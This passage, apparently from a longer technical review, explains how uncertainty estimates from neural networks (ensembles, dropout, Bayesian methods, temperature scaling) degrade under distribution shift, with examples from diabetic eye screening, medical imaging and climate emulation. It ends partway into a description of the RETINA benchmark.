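# How well deep-learning uncertainty estimates hold up under distribution shift: medical diagnosis and climate modelling

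## Uncertainty estimates, shifted data and how the two are tested

Uncertainty estimation in deep learning means giving each of a neural network's predictions a measure of how much users should doubt it. A network that checks eye photographs for disease may output "disease, 93%", and one that forecasts ocean temperatures may output a range. A doctor can then recheck the scans with the least certain predictions, and a city planning flood defences can prepare for a range of rainfall instead of a single figure.

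Distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. It can happen when a hospital buys a new scanner, a screening programme opens in another country or the climate warms. Error rates usually go up after such a change. In *Shifts*, Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) trained a group of ten models (decision trees, in this case) to classify the type of precipitation at weather stations in tropical, dry and mild climates. The group's answers were right 68% of the time on held-back data from those climates, but only 47% of the time on data from snowy and polar climates later in the year. An uncertainty estimate would be most useful after a shift like this, but users also have the least reason to trust it then, because the estimate itself is derived from the old data.

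### What the models do

A diagnostic image classifier passes an image's pixel values through many layers of adjustable weights to produce one raw score for each possible answer. Training adjusts the weights until the scores agree with labels that specialists gave. The test suite in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2022) is typical. It has 35,126 training photographs of the retina, each graded for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, on a scale from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced form). The researchers merged the grades into two answers, one for grades below "moderate" and one for "moderate" and above, where international guidelines recommend referral to an eye specialist. The network then outputs a probability that the patient needs a referral.

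A climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into a grid of cells and simulates, step by step, how air, water and heat move between them under a given scenario of greenhouse gases. Clouds and turbulence are smaller than a cell, so the model estimates their combined effect with formulas called parameterizations. Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues (2026), in *ClimateBench v2.0*, call a model hybrid when a neural network replaces one or more parameterizations and ordinary physics equations compute the rest. In a climate emulator, a network learns to imitate the output of a whole climate model with a fraction of the computation, so researchers can try many more scenarios than they could simulate with the full model.

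### Three kinds of shift

Here x is the input, such as an image or the state of the atmosphere, and y is the correct answer. A classifier estimates P(y|x), the probability of each answer given the input. Different distribution shifts change different parts of the relation between x and y.

Covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs, P(x), but leaves P(y|x), the distribution of outputs for a given input, unchanged. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, imagine a network that learns to outline brain tumours from scans of mostly older patients. Younger brains differ in size and appearance, but a radiologist would still outline any given scan in the same way. Warming is an example in climate science. Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, note that mass, momentum and energy obey the same laws in a warmer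 atmosphere, while the temperatures and moisture a network receives move away from those of its training years. They compared global monthly records from 1979–1988 with later periods up to 2025. The later the period, the stronger the statistical evidence of a difference.

Prevalence shift changes the share of each answer, P(y), but not the kind of input that comes with each answer. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) notes that during a pandemic, the same symptoms can mean a higher probability of the disease than before because more people have it. A climate example is the heatwave labels in *TailWeather* (Liu, Boy and Makkonen, 2026), which count a heatwave when the daily maximum temperature stays above the local 90th percentile of 1991–2020 for at least three days. By that rule, 4.6% of land records in the reference period were heatwave days, and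 by the mirror-image rule, 4.0% were cold-wave days. Because the thresholds stay fixed, warming increases the share of heatwave days and reduces the share of cold-wave days. This example fits the definition of prevalence shift only loosely, because warming also changes what a heatwave day looks like.

Concept shift changes P(y|x), so the same input now calls for a different answer. Patchy grey areas on a chest X-ray that were once labelled "bacterial pneumonia" might, after 2020, be labelled "COVID-19 pneumonia", an example that also appears in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*. Climate examples are harder to identify. Zhou (2025), in *Concept drift of simple forecast models as a diagnostic*, fitted simple linear formulas that predict air pressure from its local gradients, once on the 1950s and once on the 2000s. In one common North Atlantic wind pattern,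 the gradients barely changed between the decades, but their weights in the formula changed by 21.5% for the north–south gradient and 51.5% for the east–west one. This had little practical effect, as the 1950s formula's error on daily data over Western Europe from 2020–2024 was only 0.25% larger than that of the 2000s formula. The study is a single-author preprint, and weather records from the 1950s are poorer than later ones, so some of the change may come from the records.

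The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If a hospital knows the new share of sick patients, it can correct for a prevalence shift by reweighting. For a change in labelling, Castro and colleagues see no clear solution short of tedious relabelling, and *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) ranks concept shift as the most severe kind. Real cases usually mix several kinds of shift. When a clinic in India uses a network trained on American photographs, the patients, the cameras and the image noise all change together.

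### Where a network's doubt comes from

The cheapest measure is the output probability. A network turns its raw scores z into probabilities by the rule

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

and the largest of these probabilities serves as its confidence. Temperature scaling corrects this number after training. It divides every raw score by one number T, fitted on labelled cases that played no part in the training. Suppose two answers have scores of 3 and 0. The first gets a probability of 95%. With T = 2 the scores become 1.5 and 0, and the probability falls to 82%. The preferred answer never changes, and the same T applies to every input, familiar or strange.

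One set of weights gives no hint of how much a prediction owes to the accidents of training. Other methods therefore produce many predictions for the same input and look at how they differ. The textbook way is a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights in place of single values. Given training data D, Bayes' rule sets that distribution as

p(w|D) = p(D|w) p(w) / p(D),

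where p(w) expresses what one assumed about the weights beforehand. The denominator requires a sum over all possible weight settings, which is out of reach for a large network. Practitioners therefore fit a simpler distribution, most often a Gaussian, and draw weight settings from that. This shortcut has the name variational inference.

Monte Carlo dropout is easier still, because it needs only one round of training. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units at each step so that predictions don't depend on just a few of them. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed keeping dropout on at prediction time. The network processes the same image, say, twenty times, and the spread of the outputs gives an estimate of uncertainty. Under certain assumptions, this approximates a Bayesian neural network.

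A deep ensemble consists of M networks, its components, which share one design and one training set and differ only in their random starting weights and in the order of the training data. The prediction is their plain average:

p_ens(y|x) = (1/M) Σ_i p_i(y|x).

Averaging an ensemble of networks is simple and works well. McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, explain why it often beats variational inference. A large network can fit its training data in many different ways, and each network in an ensemble tends to find a different one, whereas variational inference with a Gaussian describes only the area around one. On the usual scoring rules, the averaged prediction also scores at least as well as the individual networks do on average. In McAfee and Barnes's tests of ensembles of up to 100 networks, the gains levelled off at about 10 to 20 networks.

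Weather and climate forecasters also estimate uncertainty by drawing many samples. They run a physical model repeatedly from slightly different starting conditions and treat the spread of results as the uncertainty. Generative networks do something similar by turning random noise into plausible weather maps, with a new map for each draw. *Regional Climate Model Emulation with Diffusion Approaches* (2026) uses 50 simulations from each such network for a whole test period and 1,000 for each event of interest. However, each network's samples all come from one set of weights, so they show the range of outcomes that the network learned, and a fault in the weights affects every sample.

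Conformal prediction can use the output of any of these methods to produce a set of answers meant to contain the true one at a chosen rate.

### Splitting doubt in two

Aleatoric uncertainty is due to randomness or noise in what is being predicted, and more training data would not remove it. For example, forecasts of El Niño, the recurring warming of the tropical Pacific, lose accuracy when they span the northern spring, and McAfee and Barnes note that this holds for both physical and statistical models. A good network should report more uncertainty for these forecasts. Epistemic uncertainty is due to what the model has not learned, and researchers usually measure it by the disagreement among several models.

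Entropy puts the two on one scale. For probabilities p_k it is H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log₂ p_k, which is 0 when one answer is certain and 1 bit when two answers are equally likely. For an ensemble,

H(average prediction) = average of H(p_i) + mutual information.

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the components is the aleatoric part. The mutual information is the epistemic part, and it measures how much one would learn about the answer from knowing which component made the prediction.

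When two components both output 50/50 for two possible answers, the average is also 50/50 and the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one component instead outputs 99% for disease and the other 1%, the average and total are the same, but each component has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so the remaining 0.92 bits are epistemic. A user who saw only the averaged probability could not distinguish a borderline patient from one on whom the networks disagree. A single network with fixed weights cannot distinguish them either, because the mutual information is always zero with one component.

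McAfee and Barnes instead measure the epistemic part as the variance of the components' probabilities, summed over the answers, which is 0.48 in the second case above. This variance is exactly how much better the ensemble's Brier score (defined below) is than the average of its components' scores. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* uses total doubt, because a prediction can go wrong for either reason. Both parts of that doubt are only estimates by the same networks, and components with the same blind spot will agree with one another.

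### Three questions about an estimate

One can ask whether the stated probabilities match frequencies: of all the cases that get 80%, are about 80% right? This is calibration. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|,

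where bin b holds n_b of the N predictions. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probabilities and what happened, and lower is better. It runs from 0 to 2 when one adds up the squares over all the answers, or from 0 to 1 when, with two answers, one counts a single square. Unlike the ECE it rewards more than calibration, since it also improves when a model separates likely cases from unlikely ones.

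A separate question is whether uncertainty is higher for wrong predictions than for correct ones. Selective prediction tests this directly. The model handles only the cases with the lowest uncertainty, and a person handles the rest. The error among the cases the model keeps is then plotted against the share it keeps. If the uncertainty estimates are informative, the error falls as the model passes on more cases; if they are noise, the curve is flat. Malinin and colleagues use a variant that replaces the most uncertain predictions with true answers and measures the error over the whole data set, as though a perfect expert had taken those cases. The area under their curve shrinks when the uncertainty estimates become more informative, but also when the model's predictions become more accurate, so the area alone doesn't show which improved.

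The AUC also summarises ranking in one number. In medicine, it is usually the chance that a model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one. For uncertainty estimates, it is the chance that a random wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a random right one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

A well-calibrated model can still rank its predictions poorly. Suppose three models each read the same 1,000 scans and get 900 right. Model A gives every scan a confidence of 90%. Model B gives half the scans 98% and gets 490 of them right, and gives the other half 82% and gets 410 right. Model C also gives half the scans 98% and the other half 82%, but it assigns these figures at random, so it gets 450 right in each half.

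| | Mean confidence | ECE | Brier score (0 to 1) | AUC for errors | Error when a person takes half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 0 | 0.090 | 0.50 | 10% |
| Model B | 90% | 0 | 0.084 | 0.72 | 2% |
| Model C | 90% | 0.08 | 0.096 | 0.50 | 10% |

All three models are well calibrated on average, and the ECE detects a problem only in Model C. Model A has a perfect ECE but is useless for deciding which scans to recheck. A clinic that sent half of them to a doctor would be picking at random, and one in ten of the remaining answers would still be wrong. With Model B, rechecking half the scans would cut that error rate to one in fifty. The Brier score ranks Model B first, but by a margin small enough to overlook. A model can also rank its errors very well while every probability it outputs is far too high, and temperature scaling can help in that case. With two possible answers, it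 changes the probabilities without changing their order, so it can improve calibration but not ranking.

Detection tests measure whether a model's uncertainty rises when the data change. Researchers compare the average uncertainty on familiar and new data, or compute the AUC for telling the two sets apart by uncertainty alone. They disagree about what counts as a good result. The eye-disease test suite includes a task in which a network trains on cases up to moderate severity and is then tested on severe ones. Its designers expect a good model to classify the severe cases correctly but still report higher uncertainty. Malinin and colleagues accept a confident answer on shifted data as long as it is right. In their view, uncertainty should follow the likelihood and size of errors, wherever the data come from, and a network may well need to report more uncertainty on a rare case from its own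 hospital than on an easy one from abroad. Their standard is more useful for a clinic that wants to catch mistakes, but an engineer who wants an alarm when a scanner goes out of adjustment may prefer uncertainty that rises with the shift even when the answers are correct.

### The forecasters' measures

Meteorologists have their own scores for forecasts that are numbers rather than categories, such as temperature or rainfall. One is the spread-skill ratio, which divides the spread of an ensemble forecast by the error of its mean and should be close to 1. If the members typically lie 0.5 °C from their mean and the mean typically misses the truth by 1 °C, the ratio is 0.5 and the forecast is under-dispersed, or overconfident. The ratio is an average over many forecasts, so it has the same weakness as Model A above. An ensemble with the same spread every day could reach 1 without indicating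 the days on which its forecast will miss.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) judges the whole spread of a forecast against the single value that came true. For members x₁ to x_M and an observation y, Watson-Parris and colleagues use the version

CRPS = (1/M) Σ_m |x_m − y| − 1/(2M(M−1)) Σ_{m≠n} |x_m − x_n|.

The first term is the members' average absolute error. The second subtracts half the average distance between members, and its factor M−1 avoids penalizing small ensembles for their size. Lower scores are better. Suppose three members forecast warming of 1, 2 and 3 °C, and the actual warming is 2.5 °C. The average error is 0.83, half the average distance is 0.67, and the score is 0.17. Three members that all forecast 2 °C would score 0.5, although their mean is the same.

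One such comparison proves little, because the better forecast gets the better CRPS only on average over many cases, and a worse model can win a single comparison by luck. Watson-Parris and colleagues therefore don't rank models on quantities that amount to one global number, such as the warming since 2015. They use these quantities only to flag models inconsistent with what happened.

### Testing with labels and without them

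A hospital can find out whether its network was right, but this takes effort because, as Castro and colleagues stress, new scans arrive without true answers. Specialists can grade a sample of them, or the hospital can wait for biopsies. The eye-disease test suite has 2,929 test photographs from India, which experts graded on the same 0-to-4 scale as the American training set. With those grades, researchers can compute every measure above on truly shifted data.

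No observations of the weather in 2050 exist yet to check a network's predictions against. Climate scientists can run the network on inputs from a simulated future and see whether its uncertainty estimate rises, since entropy and disagreement can be calculated without true answers, but they cannot tell from this whether it rises enough. Checks against today's weather are a poor substitute. *Artificial intelligence and downscaling global climate model future projections* (2026) argues that such tests give no information about reliability in a future climate, and that a network with many adjustable parameters will naturally do well on present-day data.

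The standard solution is the perfect-model test, which treats a climate model's run from the past into the future as if it were the real climate. Researchers train the network on only the early part of the run and score its predictions for the later part against the simulation. Much of this work concerns downscaling, which adds local detail to coarse climate output. In one experiment, *CORDEX-ML-Bench* (2026) trains networks on the simulated years 1961–1980 and tests them on 1981–2010 and 2041–2060. *Deep Ensembles to Improve Uncertainty Quantification of Statistical Downscaling Models* (2023) applies the same idea to the uncertainty estimates themselves, training on 1980–2002 and testing on periods that extend to 2100.

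A network may do well on one climate model by luck, especially if that model warms little. Watson-Parris and colleagues provide data from three climate models whose eventual warming under doubled carbon dioxide is about 2.3, 3.6 and 5.2 °C, but they require testing only on the most sensitive. They also ask for many runs from each network and compare their spread with that of a large set of simulations. This comparison would reveal a network that had learned only the average warming, because its runs would be nearly identical.

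The perfect-model test cannot detect errors that the simulations share, for example in their clouds. Only observations can reveal those errors, and a few partial checks exist. Watson-Parris and colleagues reserve all observations after 2015 for testing, a period with nearly a third of the warming to date. In an idealized calculation that treated one climate model as the truth, adding the years 2015–2025 roughly halved the variance of the estimate of warming by 2050. They also use reconstructions of the last ice age and two other past climates.

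Stanley-Clamp and colleagues use the seasons as a stand-in for warming. They trained up to 200 small networks to predict monthly rainfall in the cooler season and tested them in the warmer one, then trained the same designs on 1979–1988 and tested them on 2019–2025. In three of four regions, the designs with smaller errors in the seasonal test also had smaller errors in the decadal test. The comparison covers only prediction errors, so it does not show whether the networks' uncertainty estimates carry over from season to decade in the same way.

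## Why uncertainty estimates fail on shifted data

Until 2019, most tests of uncertainty estimates used held-back data of the same kind as the training data. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran a large comparison on data shifted away from the training set in controlled steps. They mainly used two collections of labelled photographs: CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten classes, and the much larger ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They damaged the test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring them, at five levels of severity each. They also rotated handwritten digits, gave a text classifier posts on unfamiliar topics and scrambled categories in the records of 37 million online advertisements.

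They compared a plain network's output probability with temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of ten networks, variational inference, and versions of dropout and variational inference that need less computation and change only a network's last layer. With every method, accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates both fell as the damage grew, but at different rates. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) over the damaged versions. A quarter of the versions had an error below the lower quartile and a quarter above the upper quartile.

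| | CIFAR-10, lower quartile | median | upper quartile | ImageNet, lower quartile | median | upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

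On the easier versions of CIFAR-10, temperature scaling was better calibrated than the ensemble and needed almost no extra computation. On the harder ones, its calibration error was more than 1.5 times the ensemble's, probably because T is fitted to familiar images and then stays fixed. In the earlier example, T = 2 turned scores of 3 and 0 into a probability of 82%. If blur means that only 60% of such predictions are right, the correct T would be about 7, but finding that value requires labelled blurry images.

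The ensembles were also the most accurate method on damaged photographs, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. Size alone doesn't explain this, because a single network with twice as many filters did no better under medium or heavy damage. On the text task, only the ensembles had consistently higher entropy for unfamiliar topics.

Ensembles did not always do best. On the advertising data, the ensemble's median calibration error (0.100) was no better than the plain network's (0.097), and dropout had a better Brier score than the ensemble once the researchers scrambled more than 60% of the categories. Temperature scaling made calibration worse on this data, with a median error of 0.113. Variational inference did best on the handwritten digits but performed badly on the advertising data, and the researchers struggled to get it working on ImageNet.

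In one test, researchers trained networks on the DNA of ten classes of bacteria, then tested them on data that also included 60 classes absent from the training data. Even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was at least 90%.

Four mechanisms account for much of this kind of failure, and no single method protects against all of them.

### Confidence that grows with distance

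Many image classifiers consist of units that compute max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of such units is piecewise linear, meaning its raw scores follow straight lines that bend at certain points and continue straight beyond the last bend.

Suppose a network diagnoses a disease from one measurement x, and all its training cases lie between 0 and 2. Let the score for "disease" minus the score for "healthy" be

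s(x) = 2·max(0, x − 1) − max(0, 1 − x),

so that the probability of disease is 1/(1 + exp(−s)). At x = 2, the edge of the training data, s is 2 and the probability is 88%. At x = 5, where the network has never seen a patient, s is 8 and the probability is 99.97%. In the other direction, at x = −5, the network is 99.8% sure that the patient is healthy. Temperature scaling only delays the problem. With T = 2, the probability at x = 5 is 98%, and at x = 10 it is 99.99%.

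Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens in general. A piecewise-linear network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every raw score is a linear function of the input. If one takes almost any input and multiplies it by an ever larger number α, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, score k has the form

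f_k(αx) = α(v_k · x) + a_k,

where v_k holds the slopes for that answer and a_k is a constant. The answer with the largest v_k · x pulls further ahead of the others as α grows, and its probability approaches 100%. The proof requires only that no two answers have identical slopes in that region.

The theorem doesn't specify how far away an input must be, and as Hein and colleagues point out, it doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum. When they tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, they had to multiply images of random noise by a median factor of 8.1 before the network's confidence reached 99.9%. When they forced those images back into the valid range of pixel values, 99.9% of them still received a confidence above 95%.

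Ordinary unfamiliar pictures had a milder effect. The same network's average confidence fell from 95% on its own test photographs to 80% on pictures of house numbers, which was still far too high because none of its ten answers could be right. Training the network to be unsure about noise lowered its average confidence on house numbers to 26%, but a large enough multiplier still made it nearly certain.

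Unlike pixel values, climate inputs such as temperature and moisture have no fixed maximum, so a warmer climate can push them past the last bend. But they move by a few degrees rather than by a factor of eight, and the theorem does not quantify how such a small shift affects confidence.

### Components that share a mistake

An ensemble gives some protection here. If one component's line rises beyond the training data and another's falls, the first will give a probability of disease near 100% and the second near 0%. Their average is then close to 50%, and the epistemic part of the uncertainty is large. This protection depends on the components differing, but they have the same design and training data.

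A hospital might X-ray its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine that leaves a small mark on the image. Five networks with different random starting weights could all learn that the mark predicts disease, because it does so throughout the training data. At a second hospital that uses portable machines for everyone, the networks might then give a healthy patient disease probabilities of 96, 96.5, 97, 97.5 and 98%. The average is 97%, and the mutual information is about 0.001 bits. The ensemble is certain by every measure from the previous section, and adding another fifty networks would not change that. Using different starting weights helps when the training data fit several patterns, but here they consistently linked the mark to disease, and that link does not hold at the second hospital.

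The epistemic part of the uncertainty is also less independent of the aleatoric part than the entropy formula suggests. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, applied that formula to twelve methods on ImageNet, including deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. For every method, the two parts had a rank correlation of at least 0.78, where 1 means that both rank the images in the same order. They estimate that ImageNet itself accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45, because its ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data. A user who relies on high disagreement to identify new kinds of image and high average entropy to identify blurry ones will mostly see both rise together.

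### Weights that the training data never tested

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that a more faithful Bayesian calculation can make these problems worse, even though it averages over all the networks that fit the data and so should include some that disagree. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that comes close to the exact Bayesian answer but takes hours on eight graphics processors even for small networks.

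Their explanation starts with the handwritten digits, whose corner pixels are always black. Black has the value 0, so a weight attached to a corner pixel is always multiplied by zero and cannot affect any training prediction. The likelihood p(D|w) in Bayes' rule therefore does not depend on that weight, and its posterior equals its prior. As a result, each sampled network has a random value for that weight, drawn from the prior.

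This does no harm as long as the corner pixels stay black. But suppose 100 of them take the value 0.5, perhaps because of fog or a brighter exposure, and the prior gives each weight a standard deviation of 1. Their combined contribution to a unit in the first layer is a random number with a standard deviation of 5, which can easily overwhelm the signal from the digit. Averaging many networks doesn't cancel it out, because the units replace negative sums with zero and keep the positive ones.

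A single network trained in the ordinary way avoids this as a side effect of the penalty on large weights that its training usually includes. The penalty shrinks any weight that does nothing useful towards zero, so the network ignores the corners whatever appears in them. Blank pixels are the simplest case of the problem, which also arises when two inputs are always equal in the training data. Predictions then depend only on the sum of the two inputs' weights, and the difference between the weights stays random in the same way.

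On the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 photographs, the Bayesian average classified 44% correctly and a single ordinary network 69%, although the Bayesian average had been more than five percentage points better on undamaged photographs. On handwritten digits with added fog or brightness, one Bayesian version did no better than guessing, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90%. When the test photographs came from another collection with nine of the same classes as CIFAR-10, however, the Bayesian average beat the single network but not the ensemble.

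These results measure accuracy, so they do not directly show whether the Bayesian networks' uncertainty rose along with their errors. Izmailov and colleagues also explain why many of the approximations that need less computation avoid the problem, and they propose a prior that keeps the untested weights small. Still, the result undercuts a common argument for Bayesian methods, that a closer approximation to the exact answer must be safer on new data.

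### Changes that the inputs do not show

The mechanisms so far all involve unusual inputs, which a better method could in principle detect. Concept shift, however, changes P(y|x) and can leave the distribution of inputs unchanged. Every uncertainty estimate described here is a function of the input, u = g(x), with g fixed after training. If the input distribution stays the same, so does the distribution of u, whether u measures entropy, disagreement or distance from the training images.

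When the correct label for a set of X-rays changes from "bacterial pneumonia" to "COVID-19 pneumonia", a network that gave the old label a probability of 90% still does, and its entropy is still 0.47 bits. Its accuracy on those X-rays, however, may have fallen from 90% to 10%. Calibration and ranking both fail, but a monitoring system that tracks average uncertainty detects no change. Only newly labelled cases can reveal the problem. In practice, a concept shift often coincides with a change in the inputs, for instance because a new disease also brings a different mix of patients, and this change may raise uncertainty. The monitoring system may then raise an alarm by luck, but the size of the increase doesn't indicate how many labels have changed.

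### What newer networks changed

The networks in the 2019 comparison tended to be overconfident, and shifts made them more so. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, repeated the experiment with three older designs and three newer ones on ImageNet, with 19 kinds of damage at five levels. On undamaged photographs, the newer networks were underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, was more accurate than the Vision Transformer, an older design (86.2% against 81.8%), but less well calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.094 against 0.038.

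As the damage grew, calibration got worse in the older networks, as in 2019, but improved in the newer ones. The same happened on a new set of photographs that other researchers had collected using ImageNet's original procedure. On those photographs, calibration error fell by 0.022 to 0.037 in the newer networks and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 in the older ones.

A smaller gap between confidence and accuracy on shifted data doesn't necessarily mean that a network has adjusted its confidence well, because two faults can partly cancel out. Suppose a network is right 86% of the time with an average confidence of 77%. Blur then lowers its accuracy to 70% and its confidence to 71%. The gap shrinks from 9 points to 1 only because the network started out underconfident and its confidence then fell more slowly than its accuracy.

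It also explains why temperature scaling failed on heavily damaged photographs. For an underconfident network, the fitted T is below 1, which raises confidence and removes the safety margin that underconfidence provided. On undamaged photographs, the correction cut ConvNeXt's calibration error from 0.094 to 0.016. As damage increased, the benefit shrank and then reversed. For EVA, another of the newer networks, temperature scaling made the error 0.018 larger than no correction at the fourth level of damage and 0.034 larger at the fifth. The study's three more elaborate corrections also made EVA's calibration worse at those levels.

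A hospital can't assume its own networks will behave like this. Hekler and colleagues retrained two newer and two older designs on breast ultrasound, children's chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and cross-sectional scans of the retina. The data sets ranged from 780 images to more than 109,000. Convolutional networks combine small local patterns in an image, while transformers divide the image into patches and relate them to one another. The convolutional networks were more accurate and better calibrated on all four data sets, and the type of network mattered more than whether the design was old or new.

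The researchers tested shift only on the skin photographs, to which they added artificial damage such as black corners and stray characters. On these damaged photographs, calibration got worse as errors became more frequent, including for the newer designs. They conclude that the favourable pattern on ImageNet came from how those networks were trained, especially their earlier training on a vast number of similar photographs, and not from their designs. That is plausible, but the study did not vary training and design separately, so it can't confirm it.

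### Whether errors still rank high

A poorly calibrated network can still rank its wrong answers first for review, and the evidence on ranking is more encouraging. Mucsányi and colleagues trained 18 kinds of uncertainty estimate on ImageNet, all with the same older network design, and tested them on increasingly damaged photographs. Accuracy fell from about 78% to below 25%, but the AUC for detecting errors barely changed, except with one method designed to detect unfamiliar images.

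On the smaller CIFAR-10, however, the ranking got worse as accuracy fell. The researchers suggest that ImageNet is so varied that damaged images differ less from what the network saw in training. Most medical data sets are closer to CIFAR-10 in variety, or even narrower, so the CIFAR-10 result may be more relevant to medical diagnosis.

A stable AUC also doesn't guarantee that most of the answers a network keeps will be correct. If a network gets 250 of 1,000 images right and a person takes the 500 most uncertain ones, at least 250 of the remaining 500 answers are wrong, even when the ranking is perfect. The uncertainty estimate is as informative as before, but the network gets too few images right. A clinic in this position has to refer far more cases than it planned for, and without labels it won't know how many.

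*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026), a small medical study, examines the same question for individual pixels. Maganti trained a network to trace the blood vessels in photographs of the retina and tested it on 20 more photographs from the same collection. He scored the tracings with the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the network's tracing and the expert's, divided by the sum of both areas, so 1 is a perfect match. With strong artificial noise, blur and a fourfold loss of resolution, the Dice score dropped from 0.764 to 0.186, and the AUC for errors dropped from 0.765 to 0.655.

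According to the preprint, tracing got 75% worse and uncertainty only 14% worse. The 14% understates the loss because guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC's margin above 0.5 shrank by about 42% under strong damage, and the AUC was slightly lower still under mild damage, at 0.648. The practical benefit fell even more sharply. When a person took over the most uncertain pixels in each clean image, the error rate among the remaining pixels fell by 45.6%. It fell by only 7.9% with mild damage and 25.0% with strong damage.

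Maganti also tested the network on two outside collections of retinal photographs, one of them of children. The Dice score fell from 0.791 to about 0.73, but the AUC for errors fell only from 0.850 to 0.846 and 0.835. So the ranking held up under a moderate, real shift but largely failed under a severe, artificial one. These results call for some caution because the study has a single author and few images, and the AUC on undamaged photographs from the original collection is 0.765 in one experiment and 0.850 in another, a bigger difference than either real shift caused. Other real shifts are harsher, and the next section describes an eye-screening case in which referral by uncertainty failed.

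### Benchmarks with real shifts

Noise is easy to add to a photograph, and researchers can control its severity exactly, but it doesn't resemble the changes caused by a new scanner or patient population. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) therefore trained 420 models for eight tasks with naturally occurring shifts. Four tasks used medical images: mammograms from different scanners, tissue slides with different staining, and chest X-rays and retinal photographs that differed in equipment, patients and the share of sick people.

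In their results, ensembles improved calibration on both familiar and shifted data whatever else the researchers did, which supports the 2019 finding. Networks that started from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of images, were also consistently better calibrated than networks trained from scratch. This fits the explanation Hekler and colleagues gave for ImageNet.

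For a single network, the most effective step was to add a few unrelated pictures of textures to the data used to fit the correction, so that the data included some examples on which the network ought to be unsure. For ensembles, it was better to leave those pictures out and correct each component before averaging. Techniques designed specifically for shifted data often did no better than simpler ones. Better calibration under shift usually came with worse calibration on familiar data, so a hospital that chooses a method by its calibration error on the hospital's own patients may pick one that does badly after the next change of scanner. The El Niño forecasts discussed later can test whether ensembles keep their advantage in a warming climate.

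The main weather benchmark with real shifts is *Shifts*, the source of the earlier precipitation example. Its weather-station data can also be used to forecast temperature, a numerical value. *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data* (2021) used these data to test three new measures for numerical forecasts. One divides a model's typical error by its stated spread, which is the reciprocal of the spread-skill ratio.

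The weather baselines in *Shifts* were decision trees, so their loss of accuracy in snowy and polar climates shows how hard the shift is but not how a neural network would perform under it. A decision tree gives every input beyond its last dividing line the same answer with the same confidence, so its confidence can't keep growing with distance as a piecewise-linear network's can. The benchmark's other tasks, translation and vehicle motion prediction, did have neural-network baselines.

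In the medical task from the second edition of *Shifts*, networks outline the damaged areas in brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis. The networks are trained on scans from some sites and tested on scans from others, so both the scanners and the patients differ between training and testing, as they would when a hospital adopts a model from elsewhere.

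## Diabetic eye screening in another country

Eye screening was an early medical test of selective prediction. In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (2017), Leibig, Allken and colleagues applied Monte Carlo dropout to a network that detects diabetic retinopathy and found that it captured uncertainty better than simpler measures. According to the systematic review *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Classification*, accuracy rose notably when they set aside at least the most uncertain 20% of the photographs.

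In *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019) trained networks on American photographs and also tested them on photographs from India, where the patients and cameras were different. As a control, they passed photographs to an expert at random. Accuracy and AUC stayed the same however many photographs they passed on, so a useful uncertainty estimate has to do better than random choice. An ensemble of dropout networks did best in both countries, while single dropout networks and variational inference got worse in India.

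*Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, first presented in 2021, extends this work with more methods, a network about ten times as large and a test on severe disease. Its set of tests is called RETINA.

### How the RETINA benchmark works

About a fifth of the benchmark's 35,126 American training photographs are diseased, meaning they were graded "moderate" or worse. The benchmark tests models on 42,670 other American photographs and the 2,929 Indian ones. The Indian photographs are noisier and come from a collection in which about 41% are diseased.

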